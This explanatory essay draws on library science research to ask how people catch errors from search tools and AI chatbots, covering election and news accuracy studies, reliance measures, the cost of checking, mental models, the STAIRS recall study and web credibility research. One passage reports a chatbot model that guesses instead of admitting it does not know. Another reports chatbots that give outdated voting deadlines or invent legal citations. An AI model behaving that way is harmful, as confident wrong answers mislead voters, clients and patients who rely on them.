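# What library science teaches about helping people judge unreliable information tools

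## From an answer to a decision: what has to happen for an error to be caught

Library science is the study of how people collect, describe, store, find and judge recorded information. For about forty years, its researchers have watched people use search tools, and librarians have done most of the teaching of information literacy, the ability to find, evaluate and use information. The tools work in very different ways, but all of them can return a wrong or incomplete result that looks just like a good one. A catalog search for "heart attack" may miss a book that a cataloger filed under "myocardial infarction", and nothing on the screen shows that the book exists. A database covers only some journals and some years. A search engine ranks pages by signals such as links and matching words, which a false page can have as easily as a true one. An AI chatbot composes new sentences, some of which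 may state things that no source supports. "Unreliable" here means that the user often cannot tell from the result alone whether it is right, not that the tools are usually wrong.

AI systems now answer most factual questions correctly, but their error rates depend heavily on the subject and the product. A contractor for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put common questions about the US midterm elections to seven AI products (*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, and ChatGPT in one in ten. The nonprofit's announcement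 doesn't give the size of the October sample. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's reporting on this study and on NPR's own test, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Results for news questions are similar. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories during two weeks of February 2026. Given five options per question, the chatbots chose the right one 88.1% of the time. People do not usually give a chatbot options to choose from, so on one day in April the team also ran the questions without them, and accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70%. Newer models have come out since, and the figures have probably improved.

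Wrong answers seldom come with a warning. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This means that when the model did not know the answer to a factual question, it guessed 59% of the time instead of admitting that it did not know. The rate covers only the questions the model could not answer, so it is not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

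Even a very accurate tool does not guarantee accurate users, because much of its accuracy can be lost between the tool and the user's decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Tested alone, the language models (GPT-4o and two others of its generation) identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using its usual resources.

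### The chain from doubt to decision

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed experiments on what people do with AI answers that may be false. They focus on AI advisors that organizations offer to the public, such as an airline's service chatbot, though most of the evidence comes from related settings like AI-assisted search and quizzes. They separate three things that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against at least one other source. They distinguish attempted from successful verification, since a person can check and still miss the error. Reliance is letting the answer affect one's decision.

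Skepticism can start in two ways. An answer may look odd because it contradicts itself or conflicts with what the user already knows. Blanchard and colleagues call this output-based skepticism. Or the user may doubt an answer that looks fine because they know that answers of that kind, such as citations or policy details, go wrong more often or matter more. They call this category-based skepticism, and it depends on what the user believes about the tool. Library and interface researchers call that belief a mental model, which is the user's picture of how a tool works, used to predict what it will do and where it will fail. The mental model therefore comes first in the chain, one step before skepticism.

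An error from the voting study illustrates the steps. Bot Mutiny reported that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. If a voter who gets that answer pictures the chatbot as a machine that copies each date from the state's website, she has no reason to doubt it, and people seldom question whether a cooperative speaker is telling the truth unless something prompts them to. If she knows that chatbots sometimes repeat the rules of an earlier election, she may doubt any date they give, but she may be too busy to check. If she does check, she may land on a page left over from the previous election that happens to agree with the chatbot, and become more confident in the wrong date. If she finds the right date, she still has to change her plans.

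An error is caught only if every one of these steps succeeds, so the losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that users doubt half of all wrong answers, check half of the answers they doubt, find the error in 80% of those checks, and act on 90% of the errors they find. Checking then catches 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 18%, of wrong answers. A reference source that exposed every error looked up in it would raise this only to 22.5%, while checking every doubted answer would raise it to 36%. Where to intervene depends on which step loses the most errors, so each step has to be measured.

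Blanchard and colleagues found that researchers record reliance in nearly all the experiments, but mostly try to influence skepticism and verification without observing them. Of the 18 studies in their table, all are marked as examining reliance, six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. Neither of those two measured skepticism itself. Buçinca and colleagues, who studied nutrition decisions, recorded how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were, both of which come after skepticism in the chain. Spatharioti and colleagues, who studied choosing a car, recorded the accuracy of the choice and how deeply people searched.

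Reliance may fall for several reasons. For example, people may have looked up the doubtful answers, or they may have become warier and rejected more answers of every kind. Asking them how they felt doesn't show which happened. In the car experiment, participants reported a more satisfying experience with the AI search tool even when their decisions were less accurate.

Recording what people do on screen gives a closer view of how they miss errors, and the review singles out a study by Liu and colleagues for doing this. They planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's replies and logged how 77 participants worked on quizzes, article summaries and travel plans. The participants who relied too much on the chatbot tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading of the task. Some hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway, which a score for the finished task could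 not have shown.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Researchers who measure reliance usually count two kinds of mistake. They measure overreliance as the share of wrong answers that users accept, and underreliance as the share of correct answers that users reject. Appropriate reliance means accepting the correct answers and rejecting the wrong ones. The two rates have different denominators, and an intervention can improve one while making the user's decisions worse.

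As a made-up example, suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer also counts as a correct decision, so the user makes 76 + 4 = 80 correct decisions. After the tool's maker adds a warning, the user becomes warier and accepts 64 right answers and 12 wrong ones, which makes 64 + 8 = 72 correct decisions. The last row of the table shows a different user, who responds to the same warning by looking things up and catches four more errors without rejecting any more of the right answers.

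| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| After it, user rejects more | 64 | 12 | 60% | 20% | 72 |
| After it, user checks more | 76 | 12 | 60% | 5% | 84 |

Overreliance fell from 80% to 60% in both cases. An experimenter who reported only that figure would call the warning equally successful for both users, although one now makes worse decisions than before and the other makes better ones. Before the warning, the user made 80 correct decisions, the same number as someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

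Making fewer correct decisions can still be worthwhile if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The warier user avoided four wrong answers but discarded 12 right ones. That is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer does more than three times the harm of discarding a right one, which may well be true for a drug dose but probably isn't for a film recommendation. Experimenters seldom know the relative harm, so it is safest to report both rates together with the accuracy of the final decisions. The numbers in this example are invented, but Bo and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment with 400 people, which the review summarizes. A disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

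### When a check is worth making

Checking everything would be the surest way to catch errors, and nobody does it, for the good reason that checking takes time. A simple rule from expected-value reasoning says when a check pays. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

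*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The rule assumes that a check never leads the user to throw out a correct answer, and that finding an error in time avoids the whole loss.

A test of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gives realistic values for *p*. The start-up Oumi ran the test for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were right with Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% with Gemini 3. Google disputes the study, but only the direction of change matters here. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds 80% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer wastes half an hour. With the older model, a check saves an average of 0.15 × 0.8 × 30 = 3.6 minutes, more than the three it takes. With the newer one, it saves 0.09 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.16 minutes, so a sensible user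 stops checking. The break-even point is an error rate of 12.5%.

Out of 100 answers from the older model, 15 were wrong, and a user who checked them all caught 12, so three errors got through. The newer model made only nine errors, but the user checked none of its answers and all nine got through, so three times as many errors reached a decision even though the tool had improved. By the user's own count this is still progress, because the total time lost to checks and mistakes fell from 390 minutes to 270, and would have been 354 if the user had kept checking. It stops being progress when the half hours lost to mistakes are somebody else's, such as a patient's or a client's, and the user does not count them.

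It is less clear whether people follow this arithmetic. Suzgun and colleagues write that a system that fails 5% of the time encourages reliance in a way that a 70%-accurate one does not, but they did not test this. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. That fits the rule, but it is a correlation between two self-reports.

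Court filings suggest that the effort of checking isn't the only reason people don't check. A public database that the review cites had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for submitting invented citations. Looking up a citation takes perhaps five minutes and reliably shows whether the case exists. If a lawyer who is caught loses even 100 hours of work, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of an invented citation exceeds about one in 1,200. No reasonable estimate for a chatbot in those years was close to that low. We can't calculate a rate from the database because it doesn't record how many lawyers did check, and some of those who didn't may have been reckless. But many of these cases are hard to explain by the time a lookup takes. More likely, the lawyer never considered that the citation might be false,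 or estimated that *p* was close to zero.

The estimate has to be for the particular answer, because an average over all answers can mislead. In the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the six languages but 79.3% in Hindi, largely because the chatbots failed to find the Hindi article and answered from English sources that gave different details. The three-minute check described above breaks even at a 12.5% chance of error, so it is worth doing for a question in Hindi but not for one in French. Accuracy fell much further when questions contained a subtle false premise, the sort of slip a person makes when misremembering a story. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The Hindi answers were fluent and plausible, so a reader could tell little about their accuracy from the text. To know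 which answers to check, the user would have needed to understand how the tool finds its information.

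## How users come to understand a search tool, and why they overrate its results

In the early 1980s libraries began to replace their card catalogs with computers, and had to explain a search tool to the general public. Until then, trained searchers had done most computer searching for the people who wanted the results. Anyone could use the new catalogs, including people who would search a few times a year without help. Borgman (1985), in *The user's mental model of an information retrieval system*, tested whether such people do better if they learn how the catalog works as well as what to type. She borrowed the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between conceptual and mental models. A conceptual model is the explanation that a teacher or designer gives to users. A mental model is the users' own understanding, which may draw on that explanation but probably doesn't match it.

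### Explaining the tool or showing examples

Borgman recruited 43 Stanford undergraduates with little or no computer experience. Half read an explanation that compared the system to a card catalog. It described the search operators AND and OR as ways of combining sets of cards. AND keeps only the cards in both sets, and OR keeps the cards in either set. The other half read background information like that in system manuals, with one sentence on each operator. Both groups got the same worked examples and the same list of searchable fields.

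The students first had to complete 14 simple tasks in less than 30 minutes. Nine of the tasks repeated examples from the instructions, which also gave the results. Eleven of the 43 students failed, at the same rate in both groups. Those who failed took 39 minutes on average, while those who passed took 18. Frequent visitors to the library were more likely to fail than infrequent ones.

Borgman had usable data from 28 students, who searched about 6,000 catalog records to answer 15 questions of the sort that undergraduates bring to a reference desk. On the five simple questions, the two groups did equally well. On the ten complex questions, which required students to search several fields and combine the results, those who had read the card-catalog explanation answered more of them correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The computer also logged every step,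 and Borgman sorted the steps into 12 types. She compared how often each type occurred and which types followed which, and found no difference between the groups on simple questions but a highly significant one on complex questions. The explanation therefore changed how students searched, but it is uncertain whether it made them search better. Borgman considered her hypothesis supported but was reluctant to generalize beyond this sample.

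Borgman also asked the students to describe how the system worked. Only three of the 14 who had read the card-catalog comparison used it, and six could not give any coherent picture of the system. In the other group, two could not, and one student imagined robots fetching sheets of paper from bins. Students who described the system well did not search any better. Many could explain how they had approached a question by referring to what the system did, but could not describe the same operations when she asked how the system worked. She suggested that people may use one model to solve problems and another to give explanations. If so, an interview or a quiz about how a tool works is a poor guide to how someone will use it.

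*Instruction for Web Searching* (Colaric, 2003) tested the question again by comparing three sets of printed instructions for using a search engine. The first gave worked examples with short directions, as search engines' help pages did at the time. The second explained how a search engine works, and the third added illustrations to that explanation. Colaric analyzed results from 173 undergraduates, who were tested before and after the lesson. All three groups improved. After adjustment for earlier scores, the examples group averaged 9.5 out of 18 for the quality of their queries, the explanation group 8.6 and the illustrated group 8.5.

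The evidence that the examples group did better than the illustrated group is weaker than Colaric reports. She calls the difference significant, but the test statistic she cites, 14.19, is the one her table lists for the effect of the students' earlier scores. The table lists 2.68 for the effect of the teaching method, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. The gap was larger among the students who had scored lowest before the lesson (8.8 against 5.6), and she suggests that beginners may learn best from examples and benefit from explanations later. But that subgroup was small, and she chose it after seeing the main results.

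Borgman's advantage for explanations and Colaric's advantage for examples both fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and they concern different tasks. Borgman's students ran searches that took several steps on a working system. Colaric's students wrote queries on paper and never saw what they would have retrieved. Examples may be enough for writing an ordinary query, and an explanation may help when a search gets complicated, but neither study establishes this. The studies agree more firmly that students who had read an explanation of the tool were not significantly better at explaining it afterward. Colaric scored those descriptions out of 12, and every group averaged below six.

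Neither researcher taught students where the tool would fail, as some recent training for AI users does, but one question in Colaric's test was about a limit of the tool. She asked whether search engines look at all the sites on the web. They don't, and a user who knows this has a reason to suspect that something is missing. The students learned rather little about the tool's limits from the lesson. Correct answers to this question rose from 64% to 71%, but wrong answers, as opposed to not knowing, also rose, from 18% to 22%. The students learned more about how to operate the tool. Correct answers on whether OR retrieves more than AND rose from 62% to 91%.

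### What people learn from use

Most people never receive instructions for a search tool and work out how it operates from what it does. In *User Misconceptions of Information Retrieval Systems*, Chen and Dhar (1988) watched 30 business students think aloud while looking for books on subjects they chose in New York University's online catalog. Twenty-five had mistaken ideas about the system itself, and many more mistakes came from the way librarians assign subject headings. Catalogers put each book under the most specific heading that fits, so a book on corporate planning does not appear under "planning", though one student reasonably assumed it would. More than 70% of the students searched with terms that were too broad. A two-volume handbook listed the official headings, but only one of the 30 students asked for it or opened it.

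Two of these searches show when a user becomes suspicious. A student who typed "human factors" got no matches, but knew his subject well enough to declare this impossible. He was right, since the books were under "human engineering". Another student typed "career", got one book, and took it to be all the library had. More than 50 others were listed under headings such as "occupations" and "vocational guidance". Even users who get no matches don't always doubt the search. A student looking for the Contadora peace plan, a diplomatic initiative for Central America, was convinced that the topic was too recent and specific for any book, although the library had several.

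In *Why Are Online Catalogs Still Hard to Use?*, Borgman (1996) divided what searchers need to know into three layers. Technical skill is knowing how to type a command. Semantic knowledge is knowing when to use each feature of a particular system. Conceptual knowledge is understanding how to turn a need for information into a query. In earlier work, she had also included in conceptual knowledge the ability to tell a failed search from a gap in the collection. She wrote that instruction too often covers only the technical layer. She also cited research in which scientists and engineers, despite their training in logic, often swapped AND and OR because "and" makes a group bigger in ordinary speech.

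Web search engines removed most of the technical layer, since anyone can type a few words into a box, but people still know only some of what happens next. For *Investigating searchers' mental models to inform search explanations* (2019), Thomas, von Billerbeck and colleagues surveyed more than 400 people and interviewed 11 about how search engines choose and order results. Respondents understood that popularity, wording and personalization matter, but showed little understanding that engines also factor in how recent a page is and vary the results. They also had incorrect ideas about whether websites can pay for a higher rank. They knew most about what the results page already shows, for example by marking advertisements and printing matching words in bold. This suggests that people learn from labels in the interface, though a one-time survey can't rule out that they knew these things anyway.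 An earlier experiment by Muramatsu and Pratt (2001) also supports this, showing that people understand a search engine better when it displays how it has altered their query.

Chatbot users have even less to go on. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 regular users of AI chatbots and watched each carry out four searches. The participants were unusually well informed. Of the 14 who gave their details, 13 had a master's degree and one a doctorate, and the group rated its own technical knowledge at 8 out of 10. Nearly all could say that a language model had learned from a large amount of internet text, but 11 were unclear about how the data, the model and their question combined to produce a reply. One explained that the system calculates which word is likely to come next, but soon afterward said that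 it finds material in a database and assembles an answer from it. Another had noticed that the quality of replies varied at night and thought website traffic might be the reason.

These confusions matter because the two pictures lead to different predictions. Someone who imagines a database will expect any name or date in a reply to be correct, while someone who imagines a machine that continues text plausibly will expect invented names and dates to look just like real ones. A person who switches between the pictures can't use either to decide which sentence needs checking. Many participants were wary of chatbots in general, partly because of limitations they had imagined, and especially on risky questions such as whether a wild mushroom was edible. They looked things up on the web, compared several chatbots, or questioned the same chatbot again, although that last method adds no second source.

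Degachi and colleagues also tried to improve participants' understanding through the interface. The first version of their chatbot showed only its answer. The second added links to sources, the third also showed the search query the system had constructed, and the fourth also stated whether the answer was in the source documents. People liked the links and often clicked on them, but only three participants concluded from them that the chatbot had searched the web before answering. Others had used chatbots that made up links or attached them afterward, and weren't sure what these links meant. Showing the query was useful in a way the designers had not intended, because people copied it into an ordinary search engine to check for themselves. Average satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, fell from 5.0 with the first version to 3.4 with the third, then rose to 4.3 with the fourth. There were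 only 16 participants, and they all saw the versions in the same order, so these differences could easily be due to chance or fatigue.

### Recall, precision and the documents nobody sees

The student who searched for "career" would have needed to know how many books she had not found. Information scientists describe this with two measures, which are easiest to define for a tool that returns a list of documents:

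precision = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all documents retrieved

recall = relevant documents retrieved ÷ all relevant documents in the collection

Precision is the share of the list that is useful, and recall is the share of the useful material that appears on the list. The "career" search had a recall of at most 2%, even if the single book was exactly what the student wanted.

The user can work out precision by reading the list. Recall is a different matter, because its denominator includes documents that the user has never seen. Suppose that two people each get a list of ten documents and find eight of them useful:

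| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on the list | 10 | 10 |
| Useful documents on the list | 8 | 8 |
| Useful documents in the collection | 10 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |

The first person has missed two useful documents and the second has missed 32. Their screens look the same, so neither can tell whether they have missed a few documents or many, however carefully they read the results.

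The best-known measurement of this problem comes from Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), a study of STAIRS, an IBM program that could search every word of a large collection of documents. A company was using STAIRS to prepare its defense in a lawsuit over the construction of the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The two principal defense lawyers said it was essential to the case that they find at least 75% of the documents relevant to any question.

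The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals with experience of STAIRS turned these into queries. A lawyer read the retrieved documents, graded each as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and asked for more searching if necessary. The process continued, often through many revisions, until the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, which meant believing that the search had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then measured the results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods.

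To calculate recall, the researchers had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. They could not read 40,000 documents for every request, and a random sample of the whole collection would not have worked because for most requests fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant. Instead, they looked where missed documents were likely to be, using a method Blair (1996) explains in *STAIRS Redux*. If a lawyer had accepted the results of a query for documents containing words A, B, C and D, the researchers examined documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. They also added synonyms. They drew random samples from these groups and sent them to the lawyers, who graded the documents without knowing that they came from outside the lawyers' own search results.

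Precision averaged 79%, so about four out of five documents that the lawyers received were useful. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% that the lawyers believed they had achieved in all of them. True recall may well be lower, since the researchers looked for missed documents in only part of the collection. According to Blair, a typical request had 100 to 200 relevant documents. At average recall and precision, a lawyer whose request had 150 would receive 38 documents, find 30 of them useful, and never see the other 120 relevant ones.

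The searches failed because people write about the same thing in different words. When the lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Writers who were critical of what had happened used that word, but those who might have been to blame preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everybody knew why they were there. Another search used the phrase "trap correction". Other documents called the same thing the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system", its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours finding these terms, and stopped because they ran out of time.

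A large collection makes matters worse, because a single word may bring up thousands of documents and the searcher has to add more words to get a list short enough to read. Blair and Maron give an illustration with invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word and a 70% chance that a relevant document contains it. For a second word, let the chances be 50% and 60%. A query that requires both words then finds a given relevant document with a probability of

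0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

or about one in eight. With five required words and a 70% chance at every step, the probability is 0.7 to the tenth power, or less than 3%. The calculation treats the words as independent. In reality, words on the same subject tend to occur together, so recall falls more slowly than this, and the paralegals ran several queries for each request. But requiring another word can never bring in a document that the shorter query missed. It makes the list shorter and usually more precise, which the user can see, and often less complete, which the user can't.

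The lawyers did not notice how many relevant documents they were missing, even though they knew the collection very well. They and the paralegals had spent a year selecting its documents and had seen every one. Blair writes that they sometimes remembered more relevant documents than they had found. They would then keep searching, and by the end they always believed they had reached 75%. Blair and Maron attribute this to people recognizing a document much better than they recall its wording. The lawyers graded documents very consistently when they saw them, but they remembered only the gist of those they were looking for, and STAIRS required the exact words.

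The lawyers had doubts and acted on them, but their check failed because it used the same tool and search words chosen by the same few people. A second search is more informative if it starts from different words. Suppose that each person in the table runs a second search and finds five useful documents. If the first person has already seen four of them, their first search probably found about four fifths of the useful documents that exist. If the second person has already seen only one, their first search probably found about a fifth. This method assumes that the two searches are independent, which they rarely are, so it tends to underestimate what is missing. Even so, a second list full of useful and unfamiliar documents is a clear warning that the first search missed a lot.

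The reason the lawyers' estimate was so high is less certain. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers had mistaken precision for recall, taking a list full of good documents for a complete one. If so, they should have been satisfied most quickly with the most precise results. Precision was a little higher for the requests they accepted without revision, at 85% against an average of 79%, but the difference was not significant. Blair favors an idea from Don Swanson, a pioneer of computer text searching, who wrote in 1960 that finding so much on any subject "creates an illusion that little remains hidden". The manufacturer's confidence may also have contributed, since IBM said its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90%.

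The study caused an argument that lasted for years. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) objected that 20% recall with 75% to 80% precision was normal, and even rather good. He compared it with Medlars, a medical search service with more than 700,000 documents that human experts had indexed by subject. A 1960s evaluation of Medlars had found average recall of 58% and precision of 50%. When searchers narrowed their queries enough to reach 80% precision, recall dropped to 19%, almost exactly the STAIRS result. Broad queries could reach 89% recall, but searchers then had to read 500 to 600 documents, of which a fifth were relevant. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron had recommended human indexing without comparing the two methods. In studies that had compared them, automatic searching did at least as well. In a test on 44,000 NASA records, searching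 titles and abstracts reached 78% recall and 63% precision, while expert indexing reached 56% recall and 74% precision.

Blair and Maron published a point-by-point response in 1990. In his 1996 article, Blair argues more generally that recall figures from different studies are hardly comparable, because an evaluator who makes little effort to find the missed documents will find few of them and report high recall. He also argues that conditions for STAIRS were unusually favorable. IBM brought potential customers to watch these same lawyers and paralegals search, because it thought them better demonstrators than its own staff. The company had also paid for a thesaurus of related terms, which took an engineer 18 months and cost about $150,000. It did not lead to a single relevant document that the ordinary searches had missed, since it linked engineering terms and the lawyers needed the various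 ways people talk about blame. Blair partly concedes Salton's other point. He confirms that he and Maron had made no comparison with manual indexing, and accepts that searching full text had become better than nothing now that most documents started out on a computer.

Salton was probably right that the study could not show manual indexing to be superior. But he did not dispute the finding of 20% recall, and the comparison with Medlars doesn't explain why experienced lawyers thought it was 75%. If such recall is normal for a precise search, many other people have been in their position. Someone who wants a museum's opening hours needs only one correct page. But low recall matters when the user draws a conclusion from everything the search returned, such as that no study has found a side effect, or that nobody had warned of the accident. One missed document can overturn a conclusion like that,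 and the user can't discover it by reading the retrieved documents more carefully.

### Overrating one's own skill, and the tool's answer

People also overrate their own ability to search and evaluate. Melissa Gross and Don Latham, in *What's Skill Got to Do with It?* (2012), tested first-year college students on information literacy and asked them to estimate their own skills. Many of those who scored below the test's proficient level believed they were above average, and some proficient students misjudged themselves too. A common explanation is that judging a search takes the same knowledge as doing one, so people who lack that knowledge can't tell that they lack it. But part of the gap is statistical, because people at the bottom of a scale have little room to underestimate themselves, and bad luck on the day lowers a test score without lowering self-confidence.

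The finding means that the students who most need instruction are unlikely to ask for it, and that self-reports are a poor way to find out whether a course has worked. But better skills would not have been enough for the STAIRS lawyers, who were experts on their case and worked with practiced searchers. They could not see what they had missed, and a more skilled person looking at the same list could not have seen it either.

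An AI search tool puts another layer between the user and the documents. It reads some pages and writes an answer, so the user may not see even the retrieved pages without opening the sources. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), the car-choice study mentioned earlier, reports two online experiments that randomly assigned people to a search tool based on a language model or to a traditional search engine. People with the AI tool were more satisfied, finished faster, and asked fewer but more complex questions. When the AI's information was reliable, their decisions were about as accurate as those of people with the search engine. When it was wrong, they tended to accept it.

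A preprint of the study, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports that the vast majority of participants who made any mistake made it on one difficult item, which the researchers had deliberately included among routine ones. Mostly because of this item, accuracy varied more among people using the AI tool than among those using the search engine. Users' accuracy depended on the tool's rather than on any general carelessness, and they could not tell from a quick, pleasant search when the tool was wrong.

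In the second experiment, however, the AI tool itself gave some users a hint: a simple color code that marked text as possibly wrong. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* reports that these users spotted substantially more of the incorrect information and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures stayed the same. But highlighting can only help with statements that are in the answer. It would not have helped the student who found one book about careers, because everything on her screen was correct.

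## What people look at when they judge whether information is credible

Researchers use "credibility" to mean how believable something seems to the person reading it, so a false page can be highly credible. Early studies of the web mostly asked people which features made them believe a site. In April 2002, a consumer project called Consumer WebWatch released a telephone poll of 1,500 American internet users, in which respondents called features such as a privacy policy vital. Consumer WebWatch then wanted to know whether people look for these features when they view a real site.

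### The Stanford web credibility study

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues asked 2,684 people to compare the credibility of live websites. They chose 100 sites, ten in each of ten categories: e-commerce, entertainment, finance, health, news, nonprofits, opinion or review, search engines, sports and travel. They recruited participants through charities, which received $5 for each person who finished. Each participant visited two randomly chosen sites from one category, said which was more credible, and could leave a comment on each. The researchers analyzed 2,440 comments. Two coders independently labeled the topics of each comment, and a third settled disagreements. A comment could have several labels, so one that called a site professional-looking but biased counted under both design and bias.

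Participants mentioned a site's look, including its layout, fonts, images and colors, in 46.1% of the comments. One man, who admitted to being superficial, first noticed that one financial site was "a soothing green (sort of like money)" and the other a jarring purple. The next most common topics were how the site organized its information (28.5%) and how broad or focused it was (25.1%). Participants mentioned accuracy in 14.3% of comments, the site's name or reputation in 14.1%, and the identity of whoever ran it in 8.8%. They mentioned a privacy policy in fewer than 1% and never mentioned whether the site corrected its mistakes.

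In 3.6% of the comments, people described testing the site. One woman looked for hypothyroidism on a health site and couldn't find it, although the disease is common. People who commented on accuracy often compared the site with what they already knew. Participants could also think about more than appearance when the type of site gave them a reason to. They brought up bias in 30.2% of comments on news sites but only 1.9% of those on travel sites, and they asked who was behind a site far more often when it belonged to a charity.

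### Noticing a feature and giving it a meaning

Fogg and colleagues explain the mismatch between the poll and the comments with prominence-interpretation theory. It holds that a feature affects a judgment of credibility only if two things happen. The person has to notice the feature (prominence), and then has to give it a meaning, good or bad (interpretation). The researchers write this as a product:

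prominence × interpretation = impact on credibility

Suppose a privacy policy adds two points to a site's rating among people who notice it, and an attractive design adds one (these scores are invented). If 1% of visitors notice the policy and 46% notice the design, the policy raises the average rating by 0.02 points and the design by 0.46. A poll doesn't show this difference because asking about privacy policies makes everyone think of them, so it measures interpretation but not prominence.

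The theory is close to common sense and doesn't predict which features people will notice, but it helps separate two reasons why people ignore a warning sign. Someone who never noticed that an article has no author needs a prompt to look, while someone who noticed but thought it unimportant needs to learn why it matters. Missing features are probably the hardest to notice, since nothing on the screen draws attention to their absence.

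The 46.1% may not be the share of people who judge by appearances. A comment written after a brief look shows what someone noticed and found easy to put into words, which may not be what they acted on. A participant could prefer a site because she knew the company and then write about its colors. Fogg and colleagues accept that noticing something and commenting on it are not quite the same. They add that design was perhaps their broadest category and that the participants, who were helping a charity, had no personal need for the information. People with little at stake tend to rely on superficial cues, so the researchers expected design to matter less, though still to matter, to someone looking up a relative's illness.

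In *The Goldilocks zone*, Wobbrock, Hattatoglu and colleagues (2021) avoided part of this objection by removing the content. They showed 31 undergraduates 24 imitation news pages with meaningless Latin text and blurred pictures, and asked how believable each would seem if it had real content. In a second experiment, 30 other students saw real and fake news articles flash past at 5,600 words per minute, about 20 times normal reading speed. Article length, the number and density of images, and the typeface all affected the ratings, and pages that avoided extremes got the highest ratings. This suggests that appearance can change people's judgments, not just the comments they make afterwards. But these students had only appearance to judge by, so the experiments can't show how much appearance matters when people can read the page.

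### What experts looked at

In a companion study, *Experts vs. Online Consumers*, Stanford, Tauber and colleagues (2002) asked eight health experts and seven finance experts to judge the same ten sites in their field that the consumers had seen. The experts first judged the sites in pairs, then ranked all ten.

| Topic of the comment | Consumers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Health sites: design | 41.8% | 7.6% |
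| Health sites: name, reputation or affiliations | at most 16.5% | 43.9% |
| Health sites: motive of the organization | 17.8% | 22.7% |
| Finance sites: design | 54.6% | 16.4% |
| Finance sites: scope of the information | 18.9% | 40.3% |
| Finance sites: motive of the organization | 21.0% | 35.8% |
| Finance sites: bias | 8.5% | 29.9% |

In 25.8% of their comments, health experts also mentioned whether a site cited its sources. The consumer study had no coding category for this, so it didn't measure how often consumers mentioned it.

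Some of the gap between experts and consumers may come from the task. The experts wrote under their own names and knew that a consumer watchdog would read their comments, which would discourage them from praising a site's colors. The consumers didn't know who was behind their study. *Please advise*, a later study of people who had actually used the web for health or financial advice, found that their reasons for trusting a site were similar to what experts looked for.

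Experts and consumers ranked the ten health sites in nearly the same order, even though they gave very different reasons. This agreement complicates the usual lesson that consumers judge badly. Both groups put the same four sites at the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Perhaps the consumers had better reasons than the ones they gave. Or perhaps design was a rough guide to credibility because respected medical organizations could afford good designers. Design worked less well for at least one finance site, ShareBuilder, which consumers ranked third and experts seventh, and it would fail completely on a polished site built to deceive people.

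### Trust in the search engine's order

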